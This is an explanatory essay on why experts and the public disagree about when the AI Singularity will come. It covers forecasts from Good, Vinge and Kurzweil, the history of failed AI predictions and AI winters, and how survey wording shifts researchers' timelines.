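# Why experts and the public disagree about when the Singularity will come, and how early warnings are received

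## What the Singularity is and who disagrees about its date

The Singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human abilities and improves itself so fast that what follows is hard to foresee. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have predicted widely different dates for it. Some forecasters expect the decisive step in 2027. In surveys, AI researchers tend to expect it around the middle of the century, and some critics think it will never happen. People in the field use "timeline" to mean an estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a range of years with probabilities.

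A forecast that the Singularity is near is often also a warning, because many of the people who make such forecasts think the event could go badly. An early warning is a public statement, made before most experts agree, that a large change or danger may be near. It may be a false alarm, which is a warning of something that does not happen. Staying silent risks a miss, which is a failure to warn of something that does happen. Whether people dismiss today's warnings for good reasons or for social ones depends partly on what the warnings claim, which has changed over sixty years.

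### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The word is older than its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced it to the mathematician John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam, a colleague, recalled discussing with him technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, with people still doing the inventing.

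I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed the mechanism behind the Singularity in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His argument does not establish how fast each round would go. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the machines do not improve fast enough to compensate, progress will slow down instead.

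Good thought someone would probably build an ultra-intelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." But he also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

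Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its name and its darker tone at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was intelligence greater than human, which he thought could come from four sources: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, people joined so closely to computers that they count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Once such minds drive progress, he argued, human forecasters must discard their models, much as an animal could not have forecast human history. He based his date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and Vinge did not want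 a forecast that always stayed thirty years away.

He also wrote that if the Singularity were not going to happen, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work it needed, and nothing would ever wake up. He expected critics of machine intelligence to "have good press" until hardware matched the brain. After that the idea would become commonplace, but the event might still surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

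The most famous date belongs to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and he put the Singularity at about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the arithmetic from the book:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new hardware performs at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
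- Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together is also about 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's new hardware has a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 combines a hardware projection with a judgement about how much change counts as a Singularity. He placed the Singularity at the end of this series because he thought the change would not be profound enough before then. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why adding a whole humanity's worth of computing every year, in the early 2030s, would not already be profound. Another weakness is that he never estimated how long the software would take. He agreed that hardware alone was not sufficient, and expected a fast-growing understanding of the brain to supply the rest.

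Sources that date the Singularity to 2045 describe it differently. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Kurzweil said that the intelligence of the combined human and machine civilisation will have multiplied a billionfold by then. According to the publisher's text for his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* describes 2045 as the point at which people no longer control AI.

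### One word for several events

Two statements by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, show how loosely the word "singularity" is now used. In July 2026 he said on a podcast: "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Taken literally, the statements conflict, but Altman was probably using the word to describe a mood. He could do so because, as Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. For a package of articles called "Welcome to the Singularity", Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gathered views on whether AI can be morally good, whether people should merge their brains with it and whether it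 will become conscious, none of which is a question about self-improvement.

The idea of the Singularity involves four more definite events. One is the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters need a more precise definition before they can date it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

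The automation of AI research is a narrower event and the closest to Good's argument. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the big companies, forecasts when one version of it, the "superhuman AI researcher", will arrive. Roughly, a company has reached this point when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought this would more likely than not happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down.

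Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Some predicted dates for it are also near. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported in November on experts who thought it might come as soon as the next year. Economic transformation is a change in growth, work and daily life at least as large as the industrial revolution.

People who expect the Singularity soon usually expect these events in quick succession. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides their view into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey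 with the Forecasting Research Institute because people disagreed about whether automated AI research would transform the economy at all.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario for 2030 in which AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even then, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 3.5% a year, a rate last sustained over a decade in the 1990s. Someone with this view could agree with the AI Futures Project about what AI will be able to do and still deny that an economic Singularity is coming.

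Two people can name different years for the Singularity without disagreeing. If one says 2028 and means the automation of AI research, and the other says 2055 and means an economy that doubles every few years, each could accept the other's date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish forecasts of technical capability, practical deployment and the transformation of society, and find that confusion among them accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. But they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on definitions would not settle the whole dispute.

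### Who gives which date

Five groups matter for the comparison. Company leaders know of unreleased systems and have money at stake. AI researchers, in universities and companies, know the technology but not necessarily how to forecast. Superforecasters have top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Economists study how slowly earlier technologies changed output and work. The public has the least technical knowledge, and its beliefs affect what governments do. The date given below for researchers comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 2023 survey.

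| Group | Event | Date or probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | AGI | Some say one to four years from early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | Even chance by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Superforecasters | AGI, by the strict definition above | 2047, if it comes this century | Forecasting Research Institute |
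| Economists | The rapid scenario described above | 14% chance that it best fits 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The public | AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2037 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The dates in the table refer to different events. The public's 2037 is for a far easier milestone than the researchers' 2047. For that easier milestone, the median AI expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, so the public's date was the latest of any group. In the survey that produced the 2047 date, researchers also put the even-chance date for the full automation of all occupations at 2116. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer survey, taken in 2024, under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

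### What it takes to ignore a warning

Anyone who complains that people ignored an early warning is making four claims:

1. Somebody gave the warning.
2. It was right, or at least reasonable on the evidence of its time.
3. People heard it.
4. They discounted it for reasons other than its merits.

If any of these is false, the complaint fails. The second claim includes an alternative because outcomes alone are a poor way to judge a warning. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of disaster has not made a mistake if no disaster comes, and a lucky guess is still not good evidence. The complaint also requires that people heard the warning, because one in an obscure journal may be unknown, which is a different failure with a different remedy. Inaction alone is weak evidence that listeners dismissed a warning, since they may believe it completely and decide that the precautions cost too much.

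The fourth claim, about people's reasons, is the hardest to establish, because people seldom record why they dismissed a warning, and different reasons can look the same from outside. A computer scientist in 1970 might have read Good's article and put it aside because the machines of the day made his date seem too early. That would have been a judgment on the merits, and a correct one. The fourth claim holds if the scientist instead found the argument sound but feared looking foolish.

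### Three explanations

People who blame social pressure say that the evidence is already strong enough to alarm a fair-minded observer, but that people are embarrassed to say so because talk of machines ending the human era sounds like science fiction. A scientist who talks that way risks ridicule, and an official risks a career. Each keeps quiet, sees everyone else keeping quiet, and concludes that there is nothing to worry about. In July, Altman recalled that he and others used to bring up the Singularity over lunch, only half seriously. His remark partly fits this explanation, although people also joke about things they do not believe.

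Those who think doubt is sound reasoning reply that no hidden motive is needed to explain it. "Crazy things rarely happen," writes Williams, who is sympathetic to this position, and a claim that the largest and fastest change in human history will come within a few years starts out very unlikely. Platt's complaint adds another reason for doubt, which is that people had been making such claims for decades. Still, Williams finds no knockdown argument against a near Singularity, and thinks the best objections are to its speed and scale rather than to the direction of change.

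The third explanation is that commercial incentives inflate the warnings. AI companies need enormous investment, and the belief that their products will soon surpass humanity helps them raise it. On this view, even a warning that AI might escape control is advertising, because it implies that the AI is powerful. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that many readers accused him of buying into chief executives' hype in his 2025 article on AGI, a charge he rejects.

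All three explanations could be true of different people at once, so the useful evidence is what we would expect under only one of them. Comparing public and private statements is the most promising test. If social pressure silences warnings, people should be more worried in anonymous answers than under their own names, and they should begin to speak when a respected colleague does, even with no fresh news about AI. If incentives inflate warnings, the gap should run the other way, with company leaders more excited on stage than in private. If doubters are reasoning soundly, there need be no gap, but they should shift their dates roughly in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and their forecasts of near-term progress should be about as accurate as those of the people they doubt.

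If the incentive explanation is right, people with a financial stake should give earlier dates than equally informed people without one, their dates should turn out to be too early, and they should become more cautious after selling their shares. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers some support. In interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Other explanations also fit this result. Company researchers may have seen better evidence, and people who expect an intelligence explosion may be more likely to take jobs where they think one will start. Social pressure could also produce the pattern if doubters at these companies find it awkward to speak up. Of the 25 researchers, 20 named the automation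 of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which is more than one would expect if the idea were just a sales pitch from a few executives.

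## Seventy years of predictions about AI, wrong in both directions

Most of the case for doubting a near Singularity comes from old predictions that failed, though later writers have misdated some of the most famous ones or quoted them incompletely. Over the same seventy years, other people said just as confidently that machines could not do things they soon did.

### The early optimists

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America that there were now machines that could think, learn and create. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed version of the talk, made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a companion to Simon's work, give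 more of the last one:

- "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules keep it out;
- a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. He and Newell had helped write one that proved theorems, and others played checkers or composed counterpoint. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In an email exchange the following year, Simon called his list of predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

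Many people rejected these predictions. The mathematician Richard Bellman sent the journal a mocking *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which advised, "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, understood him to be calling their forecasts "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". This person had a substantive reason for doubt and was right about the ten-year deadline.

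Simon's most quoted line is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965. In a review of early forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960 and noted that Simon went on to say people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service and work in rough, changeable surroundings. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that do everything better, so the context qualifies Simon's prediction about jobs more than his prediction about what machines could do.

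I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, repeatedly changed his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. In his 1965 article he said only that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the century, and by 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970, although the 1959 date was for a useful artificial brain rather than an ultraintelligent machine.

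Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A wilder prediction often attributed to him is much less certain to be his. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky later recalled that at the time he had expected an intelligent system to take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no trace of that view in print before 1981.

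In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power and expected a $10 million machine to match the brain's capacity by about 2010 and a $1,000 machine to do so by 2030. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, says he forecast "humanlike abilities by around 2010" and that the hardware arrived on schedule without those abilities.

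### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser read histories of the field and traced many predictions to their original sources, partly to find out whether the famous optimists spoke for their colleagues. He places the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973, but even then the vast majority of publications on AI gave no opinion about how soon human-level machines would come. The earliest survey he found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group therefore expected it after 2022, unlike the famous optimists.

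Some of the doubters were eminent. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, gave a sceptical lecture on what they could do. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, told him his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky offered bets on what existing computers would eventually manage. Pierce asked how long that would take and whether he would live to see it.

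Muehlhauser also asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He thinks that if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly with optimists, he might well have agreed with them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he cannot set aside what he knows happened later, so this is a guess. If it is right, careful outsiders in the 1960s could have seen, before the optimists' dates passed, that they were too early.

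### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest in AI collapse. Trouble began in 1966, when an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in prospect. The government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, could not do certain things, and funding for research on them almost disappeared.

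The best-known setback came in Britain, where the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for a government research council. He reported in 1973 that no part of it had produced the major impact its founders promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion. As a problem grows, the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

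Historians disagree about how severe this AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, who worked on the robot Shakey and later wrote a history of AI, described roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One system saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The boom was mostly in narrow commercial products, and it ended around the close of the decade, when many of the industry's companies failed.

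AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, while money was still coming into the field. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, warned that expectations were too high and might end in disaster. Patrick Winston of MIT had already linked inflated forecasts to the need for funding, long before any AI company was worth billions. When funding was hard to find, he said, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

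After 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come within decades. Muehlhauser examined a collection of forecasts that includes only three published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. He thinks this is partly because experts had learned from the earlier failures, and older researchers did caution younger ones against overclaiming. But embarrassment would also have kept experts quiet. McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and people in that position have reasons to avoid naming dates, whatever they privately expect.

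### Predictions that were too pessimistic

The best-known pessimist was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. People remember him for saying that computers would never play good chess, and for losing to a program called Mac Hack in 1967. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965, none of which could play even decent amateur chess. But he did argue that strong players see what matters on the board without searching through moves, and that programs following explicit rules could not imitate this. Deep Blue avoided the problem by searching about 200 million positions a second. Optimists were wrong about chess too. In 1970, Darrach expected Mac Hack to "master the masters" within four or five years, which it did not do.

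Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely answered them, and when they did, they often misrepresented what he had written. Muehlhauser admits that before reading Dreyfus's report, he too had expected little from a continental philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger. Dreyfus was a sceptic, and his is the clearest case in this history of people discounting an argument because of who made it.

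The board game Go has far more possible positions than chess, too many for Deep Blue's methods. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years, though he said he disliked making predictions. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Critics then turned to deep learning itself, the training of large neural networks on which AlphaGo depended. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. His narrower complaint, that such networks would keep making things up, has held up better than the claim in his title that progress was stalling.

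Three older cases from aviation and physics are weaker evidence than they sound, though people who worry that experts will miss the arrival of AI often cite them.

In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright recalled saying in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away. He and his brother achieved it two years later, and he said he had avoided all predictions since. The biography that Orville authorised gives the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur made the remark after a disappointing season of glider tests, so it probably reflects his discouragement more than a considered estimate.

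In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in The Times and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with particles used more energy than it released, but he wrongly generalised to methods that nobody had yet discovered. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less certain than he sounded, and that he privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on nuclear energy.

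Enrico Fermi's forecast holds up best in this record. Critics say that in 1939, three years before he built the first reactor, he was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. According to Szilard's recollections, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. One success does not refute a ten per cent estimate, and Fermi went on to do the experiments. He and Rabi disagreed about how seriously to take such a chance.

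### Always twenty years away

Anecdotes can support either side, so researchers have tried counting predictions. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year the forecaster named with a 50% chance. The resulting dates often differed by fifty years or more.

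Thirty-four of the 95 forecasts, or 36%, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. *AI timeline predictions*, a post on the same data, calculates that about 40% fall 15 to 25 years ahead, excluding forecasts of more than 75 years. A date about twenty years off suits forecasters because it makes their work sound important, and they may retire before it can be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 62 forecasts labelled "expert" with the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 16-to-25-year band held 34% of the expert forecasts and 39% of the non-expert ones, and the overall patterns looked almost identical. The 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the forecasts. This fitted psychological research showing that experts do well where they get quick feedback, since nobody gets feedback on the date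 of an invention that does not yet exist.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had read as "is this person an expert?" recorded how the forecaster had reached the date. "Expert authority" there apparently meant an expert's unexplained intuition, or a layman's reliance on experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error. Armstrong then recounted the forecasts by the forecaster's occupation, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from the rest of the field:

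| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The numbers are small, but the groups plainly differ. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 forecasts, shows a similar difference. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap does not show which group was better informed, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

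The cluster around twenty years remains after the correction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity of old and newer forecasts as weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events. A receding date can also be rational. Someone who thinks the decisive discovery has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year should expect to wait twenty years on average, and should still expect to wait twenty years if it has not arrived a year later. But a forecaster cannot reasonably keep the 5% estimate forever. If that had been the true chance from 1957 onwards, the probability of reaching 2012 without success would have been 0.95 to the power of 55, or about 6%. The long wait should have lowered estimates of the yearly chance, unless progress gave good reason to raise them again.

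### Do forecasters expect AI in time to save them?

A less flattering explanation for early dates is that forecasters hope to live forever. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly's post on The Technium, names this idea after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and Joel Garreau, a journalist. In 1993 Maes gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to a colleague, each of them had chosen the year they would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data. Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity himself and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. That assumption is generous, because it counts any date in the next sixty years as within a 40-year-old's lifetime.

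Better tests find almost no evidence that people time their AI forecasts to rescue themselves. Armstrong and Sotala estimated life expectancy for 55 of their forecasts, and only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, older people should predict a much shorter wait than younger ones, but in the cleaned data the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the pattern may still hold for mind copying, which, unlike human-level AI, would save the forecaster's life directly. Wishful thinking could also shorten forecasts in other ways.

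### Which predictions people remember

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts its entries into "closed (falsified)" and "open", with no category for forecasts that came true. It attributes the disputed Life quotation to Minsky, and it closes Vinge's forecast in 2023, although he had allowed until 2030. It also lists the 2016 claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The site's rebuttal is that the number of radiologists has grown. This addresses the advice about training but not whether the software reads scans better than radiologists do.

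More careful collections have a milder version of the problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the cleaned dataset came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who gathered the original data worked for an organisation with roots in the futurist circle, and may have had more trouble finding forecasts from other communities.

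People who volunteer a date in public also differ from people who give one in a survey. AI Impacts compared the public forecasts with seven surveys of roughly similar groups. About half the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, and the rest gave about the same dates. If fear of ridicule were stopping people from publishing short timelines, we would expect the surveys to give earlier dates. But the comparison is between different people, so it cannot show that anyone said one thing in public and believed another. The most likely explanation is that people with exciting dates were more eager to publish them.

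People also tend to remember pessimists' predictions when they turn out to be wrong. Wilbur Wright's prediction that human flight was fifty years away is often quoted because he flew two years later, but people rarely keep track of engineers who correctly said that an invention was fifty years away.

Some forecasts can't be marked right or wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to score old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge. Even precise forecasts can be hard to score if they are given as probabilities. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, in August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave AI capable of transforming the world a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His forecast is more honest than Simon's because it states its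 uncertainty, but no single outcome before the end of the century would prove it wrong.

Some of the best early judgements about AI were career choices rather than dated predictions. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews recalls people who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews thought at the time that this was a pretty bad bet, and now thinks he was wrong. A list of forecasts would leave out both their bet and his doubts.

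The obvious remedy is to write predictions down and keep all of them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic about rapid progress, did this in 2018. His *predictions scorecard* marks a prediction green if he got it exactly right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. In an early update he reported no errors and noted that his record could only get worse.

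## What surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public find

Collections of published AI predictions lean towards exciting dates, in part because the people who made them chose to publish. Surveys partly solve this problem, because the organisers decide whom to ask and can put the same questions to similar people years later. In surveys of AI researchers, the expected date of human-level AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. However, changing the wording of the question could move the date by much more than 13 years.

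### A decade of asking AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts. Some people feared that superintelligent AI might arrive within decades, while others ignored the idea or thought it was science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to know what experts believed. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

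Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. Of these, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. People who attend AGI conferences probably find AGI more plausible than their colleagues do.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since questioned a broader group. Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Grace cold-emailed leading AI scientists in 2016, and 352 of them answered questions on topics from folding laundry to human extinction. AI Impacts put nearly identical questions to 738 researchers in 2022 and to 2,778 in 2023.

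These surveys kept the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it more strictly, as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that this is demanding because "every task" includes physical as well as intellectual work. The question is also about feasibility, so a machine that nobody uses would still count. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excluded wars and similar disasters from their forecasts.

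In 2016 researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061. By 2022 the date had moved only one year, to 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which used a preliminary figure of 2059, noted that the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37. Many earlier forecasters, by contrast, had seemed to keep AI the same number of years away as time passed.

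*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a late 2019 survey of some of the researchers who had also answered in 2016. The group's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Still, these researchers showed no sign of becoming more excited in the years just before large language models became famous.

The large change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, which gave researchers new evidence. Several eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, also began to warn about AI in public, which may have made short timelines more respectable. Because the release and the warnings came so close together, the survey cannot separate their effects.

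AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and received 1,580 responses, but it did not release the full report until September 2026. Among other questions, it asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one in the month the report came out, although formally validating the result could take several years. Because the field is moving so fast, answers collected 21 months before publication may no longer reflect what researchers think.

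### How wording moves the date by decades

A framing effect is a change in survey answers caused by how a question is asked. AI Impacts tested for this in its surveys by giving randomly chosen groups different questions. It asked most respondents when they expected high-level machine intelligence, and the rest when they expected "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

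| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 120 years away |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey between high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour makes little sense as a forecast. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the gap must come from the questions rather than from one group having more sceptics.

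The first version of the 2023 paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), describes other differences between the two sets of questions. People in the labour group estimated when particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, and named one they thought would be among the last, before estimating when all occupations would be. Unlike the other group, they were not told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. It may be easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" in the abstract than replacing a surgeon, but nobody has shown which difference matters most.

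AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also varied the kind of number people had to give. Some respondents gave the years when they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others received years and gave the chance by each one. A perfectly consistent person who answers "2045" when asked for the year of an even chance would answer "50%" when asked for the chance by 2045. In practice, people asked for probabilities tend to give lower ones than the other group's years imply, which suggests later dates. Each respondent sees only one version, so nobody notices the inconsistency in their own answers.

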